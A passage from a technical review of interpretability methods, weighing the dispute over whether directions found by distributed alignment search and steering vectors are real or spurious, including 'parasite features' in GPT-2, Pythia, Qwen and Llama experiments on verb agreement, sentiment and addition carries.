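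The evidence that such a direction is spurious is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The geometry is the same whether or not the MLP takes part in the task, so it cannot show that any particular MLP is uninvolved. Makelov and colleagues rely on earlier research, which found that the circuit for a given task usually involves only a few components. If every MLP between a writer and a reader contains a direction that passes, but only a few of those MLPs belong to the circuit, then some of the directions must be spurious. This is a good reason to distrust a high score inside an MLP, but it doesn't show which high scores are wrong.

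### Newer models

Makelov and colleagues ran these experiments only on GPT-2 models. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied fourteen newer models, including Llama and Qwen models. They asked why intervening on a direction found by DAS often changes the output more than copying the entire activation that contains it, as happened with both directions in GPT-2 small. They did not repeat the row-space comparison inside MLPs.

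They prove that if one splits an activation into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of patching the parts add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. The approximation assumes that the output responds in proportion to small changes. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the remainder has the opposite effect. For the MLP in GPT-2 small, patching the whole activation gave −8% and patching the direction gave 46.7%, so by this rule patching everything except the direction would give about −55%. For the residual stream, the same calculation gives about −17%. The direction that Makelov and colleagues accept therefore also has a larger effect than its whole activation, though the proportional difference is much smaller, and a larger effect does not by itself prove that a direction is spurious.

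According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, most of the excess comes from the training objective. DAS with cross-entropy keeps rewarding a patch for making the target answer more likely, even after the patch has done as much as changing the input would. On a film-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz applied DAS to the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. In six small models, the learned directions moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as copying the whole state did. When they trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

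They also found that patching a DAS direction in the residual stream can have an effect where copying the whole state has no significant effect, mainly because the patch changes how later tokens attend to the patched one. This qualifies the advice to search in the residual stream. The residual stream at one token is a bottleneck for everything computed earlier at that token, but the model can still carry the variable through other tokens. A high score in the residual stream should therefore be compared with the effect of copying the whole activation, as with a score inside an MLP.

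Some researchers have responded by not optimising for the patching effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that divides the activation space into subspaces whose values depend on each other as little as possible, before patching them. In principle this should exclude the spurious directions discussed so far. One such direction is v = (a + b)/√2, where a is disconnected and activations have no component along b on normal inputs. The direction (a − b)/√2 is at right angles to v, yet on normal inputs an activation h has the same projection onto both, a·h/√2. Putting the two in different subspaces would make those subspaces perfectly dependent, which the method tries to avoid. This safeguard is theoretical, and real activations would satisfy its assumptions only roughly.

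### Are steering vectors unique?

Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Unlike a patch, the vector adds the same amount for every input, so it need not track any variable. A dormant direction alone could work as a steering vector, so successful steering is weaker evidence than successful patching that the model normally represents the concept along that direction.

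Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot determine a steering vector uniquely. For small changes, adding a vector v to an activation changes the output by roughly Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's sensitivities to each entry of the activation. If J sends some vector v₀ to zero, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

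and v and v + v₀ steer equally well. Infinitely many vectors then have the same effect.

The algebra is sound, but the conclusion depends on whether a suitable v₀ exists. J changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ must lie in its null space for every prompt. A language model has far more outputs than its residual stream has dimensions, so J may have no exact null space. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component. A large set of directions with very small effects is more plausible, and would make steering vectors nearly interchangeable in practice.

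Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added a random orthogonal vector to each steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text. Scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. But a vector orthogonal to v need not lie in the null space of J, and the random vectors had length 1 regardless of the length of v, so the result may show only that steering tolerates a little noise.

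They also compared two kinds of steering vector, the mean difference between contrasting prompts and the direction along which the activations vary most. The two often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. In the most extreme case, the two sentiment vectors for Llama pointed in largely opposite directions and still appeared equivalent. If one made text more positive, we would expect the other to make it more negative. Two vectors that barely steer would also appear equivalent, so the comparison is informative only where both have a strong effect.

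Neither method uses gradient descent, so these experiments don't show whether optimised steering vectors are unique. If J has a null space shared by all the training prompts, the gradient of the loss has no component in that space, and plain gradient descent leaves that part of the vector unchanged. Two runs from different random starting points could then produce different vectors that steer equally well. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite Bao and colleagues (2026), who argue that training a steering vector to maximise the probability of a target output makes it prone to overfitting. A direct test would train many vectors from different starting points, confirm that each steers strongly, and compare their directions and their effects on new prompts.

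## Are these directions errors or real findings?

In January 2024 Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, published a reply to Makelov and colleagues. They accept the underlying mathematics and got similar results when they reran the main experiment, but they reject the word "illusion" in the original paper's title. They argue that a patch that changes the output reveals a real property of the network, and that a good method should be able to find it.

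They argue that the row-space test cannot identify illusions, because it rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept. They add that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers erase, so a large null-space part is not a reason to distrust the direction. Finally, they point out that the MLP direction in GPT-2 small flipped very few predictions, so the search may have simply failed there rather than produced a misleading result.

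### Does the row-space test reject good directions?

The row-space test removes the part of a direction that the next layer erases and checks whether the rest still works. Wu and colleagues apply it to the three-unit network, which has hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). They treat all three units as one layer, as Makelov and colleagues do in the conference version of their paper.

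Both sides accept that unit three carries the input to the output. Its direction splits into

(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The output weights erase the first part, so the test keeps only the second. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and patching along the second part adds

0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) = (0, 0.32, 0.16)

to the hidden state. The output rises by 0.8, to 1.8 instead of 5. The test has removed four fifths of the effect of a direction that everyone considers good.

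The arithmetic is correct, but the second part has a length of only 0.45, and Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before they patch. Wu and colleagues mention this in a footnote and claim that rescaling makes unit three look even worse. In fact it restores the whole effect:

| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit three | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
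| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Unit three passes the test that Makelov and colleagues ran, but so does the suspect direction. This version of the network has a single output, so its row space is a line, and the two directions have the same row-space part after rescaling. The test therefore can't tell directions apart here. It can tell more of them apart in GPT-2 small, where the row space of an MLP has 768 dimensions.

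Rescaling matters there as well. Suppose the source and the base differ only along v, so only v could carry the variable. Without rescaling, the row-space patch keeps a fraction of the effect equal to the squared length of v's row-space part. That fraction averages exactly a quarter across the 3,072 neurons of an MLP in GPT-2 small, so the test would reject many good neurons. With rescaling, the patch keeps the whole effect.

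The objection is a good reason to rescale, but it doesn't overturn the result in GPT-2 small, where the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5% even with rescaling. Real inputs differ in many directions at once, so even the rescaled test is evidence rather than proof.

### Is it suspicious for a direction to reach into the null space?

The second argument is more general. A network's inputs can produce only some of the possible activations in its layers. In the three-unit network, they produce only the points on the line through (1, 0, 1). Wu and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to understand the computation should study variation within this region, and that the region need not avoid the null space of the next layer. They agree that almost every MLP between a writer and a reader will contain a disputed direction, but they call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

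This correctly rules out the rule that a good direction must lie entirely in the row space, but Makelov and colleagues do not use that rule. The residual-stream direction they accept also has a part outside the space that the name mover heads read, and they accept it because removing that part makes little difference. They object to effects that depend on a difference the next layer would normally erase.

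Wu and colleagues also say that interchange interventions stay within the region that inputs produce "by construction". That is true when a patch copies a whole activation, since the result is the source's own activation, but not when it changes only one direction, even in their own example. Patching 5 into 1 along unit three gives (1, 0, 5), and patching along the suspect direction gives (3, 2, 1). Neither point is on the line of activations that inputs produce, and the suspect patch lands slightly closer to it, at a distance of 2.4 compared with 2.8. Leaving the region therefore does not show that a direction is spurious, since a patch along a good direction can leave it too.

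### Did the search in the MLP simply fail?

Wu and colleagues judge a search by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The MLP direction in GPT-2 small had an IIA of 4.2%, on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time. In their own study of Alpaca, IIA was about 85% even in new settings. They conclude that the search found no relevant structure in the MLP. This is a reasonable defence of distributed alignment search (DAS) as its inventors use it, because a researcher who looked only at IIA would have ignored the MLP direction.

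They also criticise the measure that made the direction look important, the fractional drop in logit difference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the drop is about 50%, although the probability has barely changed. But GPT-2 small starts with a much higher probability for the right name, so its drop of 46.7% is a large change. Makelov and colleagues had also argued that no single component should be expected to flip the answer alone.

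The reruns by Wu and colleagues support this last point. They trained single directions on 200 pairs of sentences and tested them on an unseen sentence template. At the last token in layer 8, they found:

| Where they searched | IIA |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | 11% |
| Output of the attention layer | 48% |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | about 70% |
| Any single attention head | 0% |
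| Input to the MLP | 0% |
| Hidden activation of the MLP | 4% |
| Output of the MLP | 0% |

Heads 6 and 10 in this layer are among the heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified as writers of the position signal. The reruns confirm that these two matter. When Wu and colleagues searched all the heads together, leaving out one at a time, the score fell most when either of these was omitted. Yet each scored 0% alone, and together they scored less than 20%. Wu and colleagues infer that the heads share the signal. Since a head can play a real role and still score 0% alone, the MLP's 4% does not show that the search found nothing there. A graded measure is useful here because it can detect a component's effect even when that component does not flip answers by itself.

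The MLP scores also fit Makelov and colleagues' explanation. The search scored 4% in the hidden activation, where the null space allows a spurious direction, and 0% in the MLP's output. This is only suggestive, since the two scores are close and IIA does not register partial effects.

Other reruns are consistent with the known circuit. Wu and colleagues found almost no position signal at earlier tokens, even when they searched 16 of them together (3%). In layer 9, the strongest name mover head also mattered most for reading the signal, but it could not produce the right name alone, and matching the best score took up to 11 heads.

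Patches often changed the answer in the facts experiment in GPT-2 XL, so the argument from low IIA does not apply there. Wu and colleagues object instead to the experiment's design. They argue that the search risks overfitting to a single pair of facts, and that the algorithm each direction was supposed to match is trivial because it only returns whatever answer the source gives. Any model that gives answers matches this algorithm in some sense, so they expect many directions to succeed.

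These are good reasons not to treat the fact directions as explanations. But they don't explain why the effect disappeared without the null-space part, or why copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues were testing whether a successful patch shows where a fact is stored, and the experiment still suggests that it doesn't.

Wu and colleagues also object to the plots that show inputs separating more clearly along the null-space part than along the row-space part. They cite Huang and colleagues (2023), who found that a neuron's activation can correlate strongly with a concept but have little or no effect on related predictions. The plots can't establish causes, but Makelov and colleagues also patched the two parts separately. Their term "disconnected direction" refers to this same situation, in which a value tracks a concept without affecting the output.

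### Could the MLP carry two signals that cancel?

Copying the whole MLP activation in GPT-2 small does not transfer the position signal, but Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP might still contain two directions that both carry the signal but push the output in opposite ways. Patching along one of them would then expose an effect that the other normally cancels.

Their own construction can be described in this way. As before, a is disconnected, b is dormant, and the source and the base differ by D along a. Patching along the sum and the difference of a and b adds

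along (a + b)/√2: (D/2)a + (D/2)b

along (a − b)/√2: (D/2)a − (D/2)b

If we patch both, the changes along b cancel and leave only Da, which has no effect. We can describe the same activations as having either an inert direction and an unused one, or two working signals that always cancel.

Makelov and colleagues consider the second description less likely. Researchers have found attention heads that partly counteract other heads, so some cancellation occurs in language models. But strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and finding them in every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it would be surprising.

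The argument from rarity is weaker than it looks, because the cancellation follows from the fact that b does not vary and would occur for any such a and b. The experiment with random weights is more persuasive, because training cannot have produced a pair of opposing signals there. Describing the real MLP as two cancelling signals is therefore not evidence about what it learned. Wu and colleagues do not address the random-weights experiment in their reply.

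### Does the answer depend on how we divide up the network?

In the three-unit network, as noted earlier, rotated axes can make the suspect direction look natural. Keep (1, 1, 0)/√2 as one axis and add

p = (1, −1, 2)/√6 and q = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

All three are at right angles. The hidden state (x, 0, x) varies along p, but the output weights (0, 2, 1) erase p, so p is disconnected. The hidden state is always zero along q, although moving along q would change the output, so q is dormant. In these coordinates the suspect direction carries the input to the output, and unit three is the mixture:

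(0, 0, 1) = √(2/3) p + √(1/3) q

When either direction is used as an axis, the other is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours one description over the other.

Wu and colleagues make a related point with different axes: (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and unit three, which contribute x, −x and x to the output. The network then computes x − x + x, and a researcher looking for the input could reasonably choose either of the two positive copies. Wu and colleagues add that a network is especially likely to have several correct descriptions when it is complex and the proposed algorithm is simple. Aligning more of the hidden layer would rule out some of these descriptions, but probably not all.

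Makelov and colleagues accept the point about the small network but not about a transformer, where such axes would have to mix the MLP's hidden activation with the residual stream. They defend the boundaries between components on the grounds that each kind does different work. Attention heads mostly handle tasks that manipulate the text in the prompt, such as the one studied here, and researchers have linked MLPs to recalling facts and common word pairs.

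Calling these directions spurious assumes that the boundaries between components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we allow axes that cross these boundaries, calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous". The assumption is plausible for the boundary between an MLP and the residual stream, because a transformer computes the two separately and then adds them. It would be less plausible for the boundaries between heads. The reruns found that no single head in layer 8 could carry the position variable, so a component is not always the right unit for a variable.

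### Two versions of the original paper

Geiger is an author of both the reply and the version of the original paper that the ICLR conference published in 2024. He was not an author of the 2023 preprint, in which Makelov and colleagues thank him for help with the writing and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Wu and colleagues thank Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft of the reply.

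The conference version keeps the word "illusion" and the main results, but its claims are somewhat narrower. In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues contrast creating a variable with locating one that the model uses. In the conference version, they contrast fabricating a variable with robustly locating one that the model uses "in a wide range of contexts", and they add the remark about overfitting to small datasets. They also omit the preprint's long discussion of cancelling signals and of why components are meaningful units, so readers who know only the conference version may miss the assumption on which the label "illusion" depends. But the appendix does show the small network in rotated coordinates, and they write in a caption there that, with arbitrary subspaces, the two forms must be treated as "analytically identical".

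### What does it mean for a network to use a direction?

The two sides agree that DAS finds the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, that directions like the one in the MLP are common, and that patching along such a direction can change the output. They also agree that several causal descriptions can fit the same network.

Christopher Potts co-wrote both the reply and the paper that introduced DAS. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he answers people who doubt that neural networks can be understood or that the effort is worthwhile. He does not discuss this dispute, but he asks for deeper theory and for methods that lead from analysis to better models. Practical success would not settle whether these directions are real findings, though, because the fact edits discussed in the previous section can change a model's output even if the edited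 layer never stored the fact.

Potts (2026) addressed the dispute directly a year later in *Methodological disaster zone*, notes to a song about interpretability methods. He maintains that the structure DAS found is "mathematically real" and says the remaining disagreement is about whether it matters, which he regards as a difficult philosophical question. He thinks a pathway that no input could ever open is still real, but grants that it may not be relevant. He compares such a pathway to a person who could sing opera beautifully, but only in impossible cosmic circumstances.

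His distinction corresponds to two meanings of "the network uses this direction". One is that changing the activation along the direction changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small partly meets this standard, and (1, 1, 0)/√2 fully meets it. Wu and colleagues use this meaning when they say that an IIA of 100% makes an algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour "under the set of interventions we perform".

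The phrase can also mean that the variable affects the output through that direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov and colleagues want to know whether this is true, which is harder to test. Removing the direction isn't enough to tell. If we hold the projection onto (1, 1, 0)/√2 constant in the three-unit network, the output no longer depends on the input, just as it would if the direction were the real carrier. We can call unit three the carrier instead only if we treat the individual units as the network's real parts.

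The first meaning is enough for someone who wants to control the output, since a patch works whether or not the network normally uses that pathway. Someone who claims that the layer 8 MLP helps GPT-2 small choose between names needs the second. Makelov and colleagues have the better case on that claim, because copying the whole MLP activation does not transfer the signal and an MLP with random weights gives the same kind of result. The word "illusion" fits the mistaken inference that a successful patch shows a role in ordinary processing better than it fits the direction itself, which does have the effect found in the search.

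## What changes when the search fits two directions instead of one?

In every case so far, patching has measured how far apart the source and the base are along a single vector v, then moved the activation along v by that amount. A search restricted to rotations must use the same direction for both steps, but a search that may use any invertible linear map can measure along one direction and move the activation along another.

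Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that fitting two directions lets the search take a direction that separates the inputs into two groups and link it to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They call the result a parasite feature. All their examples come from the residual stream, where single spurious directions seemed less likely than inside an MLP.

They introduce the idea with a thought experiment about grammar. A language model that knows English continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are", so some direction in its activations presumably influences the number of the verb. Suppose we add a neuron to a layer, with the value −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a map can combine the neuron with the verb direction, so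 that patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" pushes the model towards "are". Someone who looked only at the patch would conclude that the subject's gender controls the number of the verb.

Makelov and colleagues described a special case in which the separating direction is disconnected and the steering direction is dormant. In general, the separating direction may hold information that the network uses for something else, and the steering direction may be regularly used on other inputs. A real model needs to represent gender to choose between "he" and "she", even without an added gender neuron. Its verb direction is active whenever the inputs include both singular and plural subjects. Neither direction has to lie in a null space, so the row-space test may not detect the link.

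### Reading along one direction and writing along another

We can write an invertible linear map as a matrix M. If r is its first row, the first of the new coordinates is r·h. Patching this coordinate in the usual way gives

new activation = base + (r·source − r·base)w

where w is the first column of the inverse of M. The patch reads along r and writes along w. Since M times its inverse is the identity matrix, r·w = 1. This guarantees that the new activation has the source's value on r.

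The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so w equals r and we get the earlier patching formula. For a general linear map, the only constraint on r and w is r·w = 1. Given any pair that satisfies it, we can build M with r as its first row and a basis for the space orthogonal to w as its remaining rows. M is invertible because r is not orthogonal to w and so lies outside the span of the other rows. M sends w to (1, 0, …, 0), so w is the first column of the inverse.

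A search over pairs has about twice as many numbers to adjust as a search over single directions, even allowing for the fact that doubling r and halving w gives the same patch. But the more important difference is how far a patch can move the activation.

### How far can a patch move the output?

Let u and s be orthogonal unit vectors, where u is a direction that separates the inputs and s is a direction that steers the output. Suppose that the source and the base differ only along u, by G.

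The best single direction is an equal mix of u and s, and patching it moves the activation along s by G/2. Patching a larger subspace cannot move it further, provided that the map is still a rotation. If P is the projection onto the subspace, the patch moves the activation along s by G(s·Pu). The matrix 2P − I preserves lengths, so s·(2P − I)u is at most 1. Since s·u = 0, s·Pu is at most 1/2.

With two directions, we can set

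r = u and w = u + λs

For any number λ, r·w = 1. The patch moves the activation along s by λG, and λ can be as large as we like.

For example, suppose the base has the value −2.5 on u and the source has 2.5, so the gap is 5. Both have the value −2 on s, and the output flips if the value on s rises above 1.

| Patch | Value on u | Value on s | Does the output flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | −2 | No |
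| Best single direction, (u + s)/√2 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| r = u, w = u + 0.9s | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |

No single direction can cause the flip here, because it can add at most 2.5 to the value on s and the flip requires more than 3. The pair adds 4.5 and also leaves the activation with exactly the source's value on u, so a probe along u would show nothing unusual.

### Real variables may need two directions too

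The obvious response is to allow only rotations, but a variable that the network does use can also require separate directions. Suppose a network stores two variables, x and y, along unit vectors e and k that are only 10° apart:

h = xe + yk

To change x without changing y, we have to write along e. But we can't read x along e, because the projection onto e also depends on y. To read x alone, we need a direction r at right angles to k, which puts r 80° from e. Patching along any single direction would change both variables or transfer x incompletely.

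Language models may well contain variables whose read and write directions differ. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), citing work by Galeone and colleagues, reports that directions that detect a concept are nearly orthogonal to those that steer it. A large angle between the read direction r and the write direction w is therefore weak evidence that a feature is spurious. A search over linear maps can find real variables that a rotation would miss, but it can also produce spurious solutions.

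### When does a suitable pair have to exist?

Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem for a variable with two values, 0 and 1. It assumes that u and s are not parallel, and that the activations h meet three conditions:

- **Steering.** There is a threshold t > 0 such that the network gives the output for value 1 whenever s·h > t, and the output for value 0 whenever s·h < −t.
- **Separation.** There is a threshold c > 0 such that u·h > c for every input where the variable is 1, and u·h < −c for every input where it is 0.
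- **Sufficient separation.** The inputs satisfy gap/spread > (m + t)/(2c).

In the last condition, m is the largest value of |s·h| on any input. The gap is the smallest distance between |s·h| and the threshold t. The spread is the largest difference along u between two inputs that have the same value of the variable.

If all this holds, some invertible linear map makes the network count as an implementation of the algorithm. The inequality comes from two demands on λ when u and s are at right angles. If the source and the base have different values of the variable, they differ by more than 2c along u. The patch may have to carry the activation from −m to beyond t, so it is enough that 2cλ is greater than m + t. If they have the same value, the patch must not carry the activation across a threshold, so λ times the spread must be less than the gap. Together these give

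(m + t)/(2c) < λ < gap/spread

In the example above, t is 1, m is 2 and the gap is 1. If the separation threshold c is 2 and the spread is 1, λ must lie between 0.75 and 1, so we can use 0.9. Inputs with different values then move by more than 3.6 along s, enough to get from −2 to above 1. Inputs with the same value move by at most 0.9, which leaves them below −1. When u and s are not at right angles, Sutter and colleagues adjust w so that r·w is still 1, and the same argument works.

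These conditions concern only distances. They do not require the network to pass any information from u to s, so the theorem applies even when the two directions are unrelated.

The proof assumes that the unpatched network already agrees with the algorithm. It shows that patching between a base and a source with the same value leaves the output unchanged, which matches the algorithm's prediction only if the original output did. In our example it doesn't, because every input has −2 on s and therefore gives the output for value 0. Patching between two inputs whose value is 1 preserves that output, although the algorithm predicts the output for value 1. The assumption is reasonable for a network that performs the task well, such as a language model doing addition, but it fails for a network that never follows the proposed rule.

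Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations, with stricter conditions. The separation threshold c must exceed m + t, and the spread along u plus the corresponding spread along s must be less than twice the gap. The first condition fails in our example, where c is 2 and m + t is 3. The limit on single directions is the reason for this condition, because inputs more than 2c apart guarantee a movement of only c along s. Their proof patches along the difference of u and s, which pushes the output the wrong way, but the argument works with the sum. So a rotation can also produce a parasite feature if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart.

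### Can gender control the number of a verb?

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasites in trained models using a map that rotates the whole activation and then applies an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. They patched one of the two. For this kind of patch, the class of maps allows everything that a general linear map allows, because the patch depends only on the vectors r and w, and the rotation can select a plane containing both. They describe the class as only marginally more expressive than rotations, which understates its power.

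These results do not directly test standard DAS, which uses rotations. They are still relevant because Grant and colleagues had already used general linear maps in 2025 to look for variables that represent numbers.

In the first experiment, Sutter and colleagues turned the thought experiment into a real search on Pythia-1b, a language model with about one billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences with masculine and feminine subjects. Under the proposed algorithm, masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent model of English should not follow this rule, because all the subjects were singular.

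They trained on 400 pairs and tested on 50 others, patching the residual stream at the last token of the subject. In some training pairs, both sentences had the same gender, and for these the target was no change. This avoids the difficulty with the theorem's assumption, but it also means the search was not required to match the stated algorithm on every pair.

The search succeeded across many layers, most strongly in layer 4, and a pair of directions had a larger effect than a single direction. Sutter and colleagues measured success by how much the patch shifts the odds between plural and singular verbs. They report the logarithm of this factor, and they ran the same test on two other models:

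| Model | Best layer, single direction | Best layer, pair of directions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 (odds × 13) | 2.46 (odds × 12) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 (odds × 8) | 2.83 (odds × 17) |

In Qwen2-1.5B the pair did better in almost every layer. In GPT-2 medium it had no advantage, and in several middle layers the single direction did much better. Any single direction is also a permitted pair (with w = r), so the best possible pair cannot fit the training data worse than the best single direction. The pair's lower scores must therefore come from incomplete training or from generalizing less well to new sentences.

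Sutter and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 medium result may mean that rotations are finding parasites in this model, or that the difference between the two kinds of map emerges only in larger models, and they leave the question open. But gender doesn't determine verb number in English, so a single direction that multiplies the odds by 13 is hard to explain as anything but a parasite. The scores don't measure how often the preferred verb changed, since a large shift in the odds can still leave the singular verb more likely.

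A fourth model gave a similar result on a different task. The language model Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged their sentiment, which should depend on the adjectives. Sutter and colleagues instead trained a map to link entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative sentiment. They patched the residual stream at the full stop, using 600 training pairs and 400 test pairs that had no nouns or adjectives in common with the training pairs.

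In layer 22, patching between a food sentence and an entertainment sentence raised the odds of the target label over the other label by a factor of 37, but patching between two sentences about the same topic still changed the odds by a factor of about four. This was partly because the training target was the label attached to the shared topic, even if the adjectives indicated the other label.

### Does Llama carry the one?

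Nobody would seriously propose that gender controls verb number, so a spurious solution there does no harm. Addition is a more realistic case. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, includes a plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers. It adds the units, adds the tens, and adds one more to the tens if the units add up to more than 9. The causal variable is whether to carry the one.

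Suppose the base is 27 + 64, which carries, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. If we replace the base's carry with the source's, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91.

Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of these sums right, but standard DAS did not find the carry in *MIB*, where the method's accuracy was at most 65% in any layer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure on four-digit sums in two versions of another model. That search used Boundless DAS, which can select many dimensions, but patching produced the exact predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems. Scores were also low on the problems used to choose the patch, so overfitting does not explain the failure.

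Sutter and colleagues repeated the two-digit search with their more flexible map. They trained on 34,400 pairs and patched the residual stream at the last token of the question. In layer 20, the patch now gave the predicted answer on at least 96.6% of 1,000 test pairs. By the usual standard, the linear map would have succeeded in finding a variable that rotations missed.

They then changed the target so that the answer had to rise or fall by some number n other than 10 when the carry changed. For example, if n is 7, patching a source that doesn't carry into 27 + 64 should give 84. Addition never requires such a step, but the search reached at least 96.6% for every n from 1 to 9.

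This is the strongest evidence in the preprint. Since the search can make the carry shift the answer by any of these amounts, we learn almost nothing about how the model adds from its success with 10. Searching at the last token probably helps, because the model predicts its answer there and we should expect to find directions that shift the answer. The search then only needs a direction that separates sums that carry from sums that don't. However, a shift of 10 could be real even if the other nine are not.

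### Does the model use the fitted directions?

To test whether the model depends on the fitted plane, Sutter and colleagues removed that plane from the activation in layer 20 and ran the remaining layers. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model. When they removed random planes instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials.

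The loss is about three extra errors per thousand sums. This is slightly more than we would expect for a random plane, so the plane may have a minor role, but a model that relied on it for the carry should have made far more errors. Sutter and colleagues caution that a small loss doesn't prove that the model doesn't normally use the plane, because later layers in a language model can compensate for a missing component. They could not run this test on gender and verb number, because the intact model doesn't perform that task.

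They also mapped how the output depends on position in the plane by moving a randomly chosen test prompt to each point on a grid and recording how the output changed. For addition, all the ordinary inputs lay in a central region where the answer stayed the same. The sums that carry and the sums that don't were at opposite ends of one diagonal. Along the other diagonal, the answer rose by 10 on one side and fell by 10 on the other.

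An idealised version shows how a patch exploits this layout. Put the sums that don't carry at (−1, 1) and the sums that do at (1, −1). The patch replaces only the first coordinate:

- A base that doesn't carry moves to (1, 1) when the source carries, and the answer rises by 10.
- A base that carries moves to (−1, −1) when the source doesn't, and the answer falls by 10.
- If both carry or neither does, the base stays where it is.

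Every pair gets the predicted answer, though no ordinary input lies near either corner. With a rotation, the drawing would be to scale, with the groups 2√2 apart and each patch moving the activation √2 along the other diagonal, half the gap. A general linear map can stretch the two diagonals by different amounts, so patches can move the activation into the regions where the answer changes.

The map for gender and verb number had the same structure. For comparison, Sutter and colleagues fitted a plane to ordinary subject-verb agreement, where the subject's number does determine the verb's. In layer 2, the patch multiplied the odds by about 74. Singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs, so one direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

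A linear map does not preserve angles, so the diagonals may meet at a right angle in the drawing but not in the model's activations. Sutter and colleagues treat this right angle as the sign of a spurious solution, but the location of the inputs is more reliable evidence, because no linear map can move them from one output region to another. If the network uses a variable in the plane, changing that variable in an ordinary input should move the activation to a region that other ordinary inputs occupy. This happened with subject number, but not with gender or the carry.

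If the region of the addition map where answers rise by 10 is as uniform as Sutter and colleagues describe, then a sum that already carries gains another 10 when it is moved into that region. A variable that records only whether to carry could not have this effect, because the carry is already 1 and setting it to 1 again would not change the answer. An ordinary test doesn't reveal the difference, because patching a sum that carries either lowers the answer or leaves it unchanged.

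### How strong is the case against the carry?

A parasite feature has to link causally unrelated directions, but Sutter and colleagues define "causally unrelated" only informally. They think two directions generally qualify if they concern separate things in the training data, as gender and verb number do, or if they do not interact inside the network, so that moving along the separating direction does not affect where the output changes.

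The gender experiment clearly meets the first condition, but the carry does not, since carrying the one and adding 10 are closely related in arithmetic. Neither condition has to hold for every parasite. The case against the carry therefore depends on shifting by other numbers, removing the plane and mapping the outputs. Together these make it likely that the search built the link in layer 20, but none is conclusive.

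Nobody seems to have published a reply to the preprint yet. Wu and colleagues' objection to Makelov and colleagues would apply here too: the patch does change the output, so the pathway is a real property of the network. That is true, but the shifts by other numbers make this defence less useful. If a search can find a pathway from the carry to any change in the answer, finding one such pathway does not help explain addition.

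Researchers don't yet know how often they will encounter such parasites. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are common, and they found parasites in each task they tried, but they designed three of these tasks to contain them. The carry is their only example of a parasite that could pass for a reasonable hypothesis. They speculate that probes and sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large set, could make similar links, but did not test this.

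Even if the variable found in layer 20 is spurious, Llama may still compute a carry. It could do so at another token or layer, or represent the carry in a form that no linear map can isolate. It may also add by a different method, since Mueller and colleagues caution in *MIB* that a model's concepts may not match a person's.

Some evidence points towards non-linear representations. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark. The only team to enter the causal-variable track substantially improved on earlier scores using two methods with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Those maps may have found variables that linear maps cannot isolate. But their greater flexibility also makes it easier to link unrelated directions, so the higher scores do not show whether the variables are real.

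## What happens when the search may use non-linear maps?

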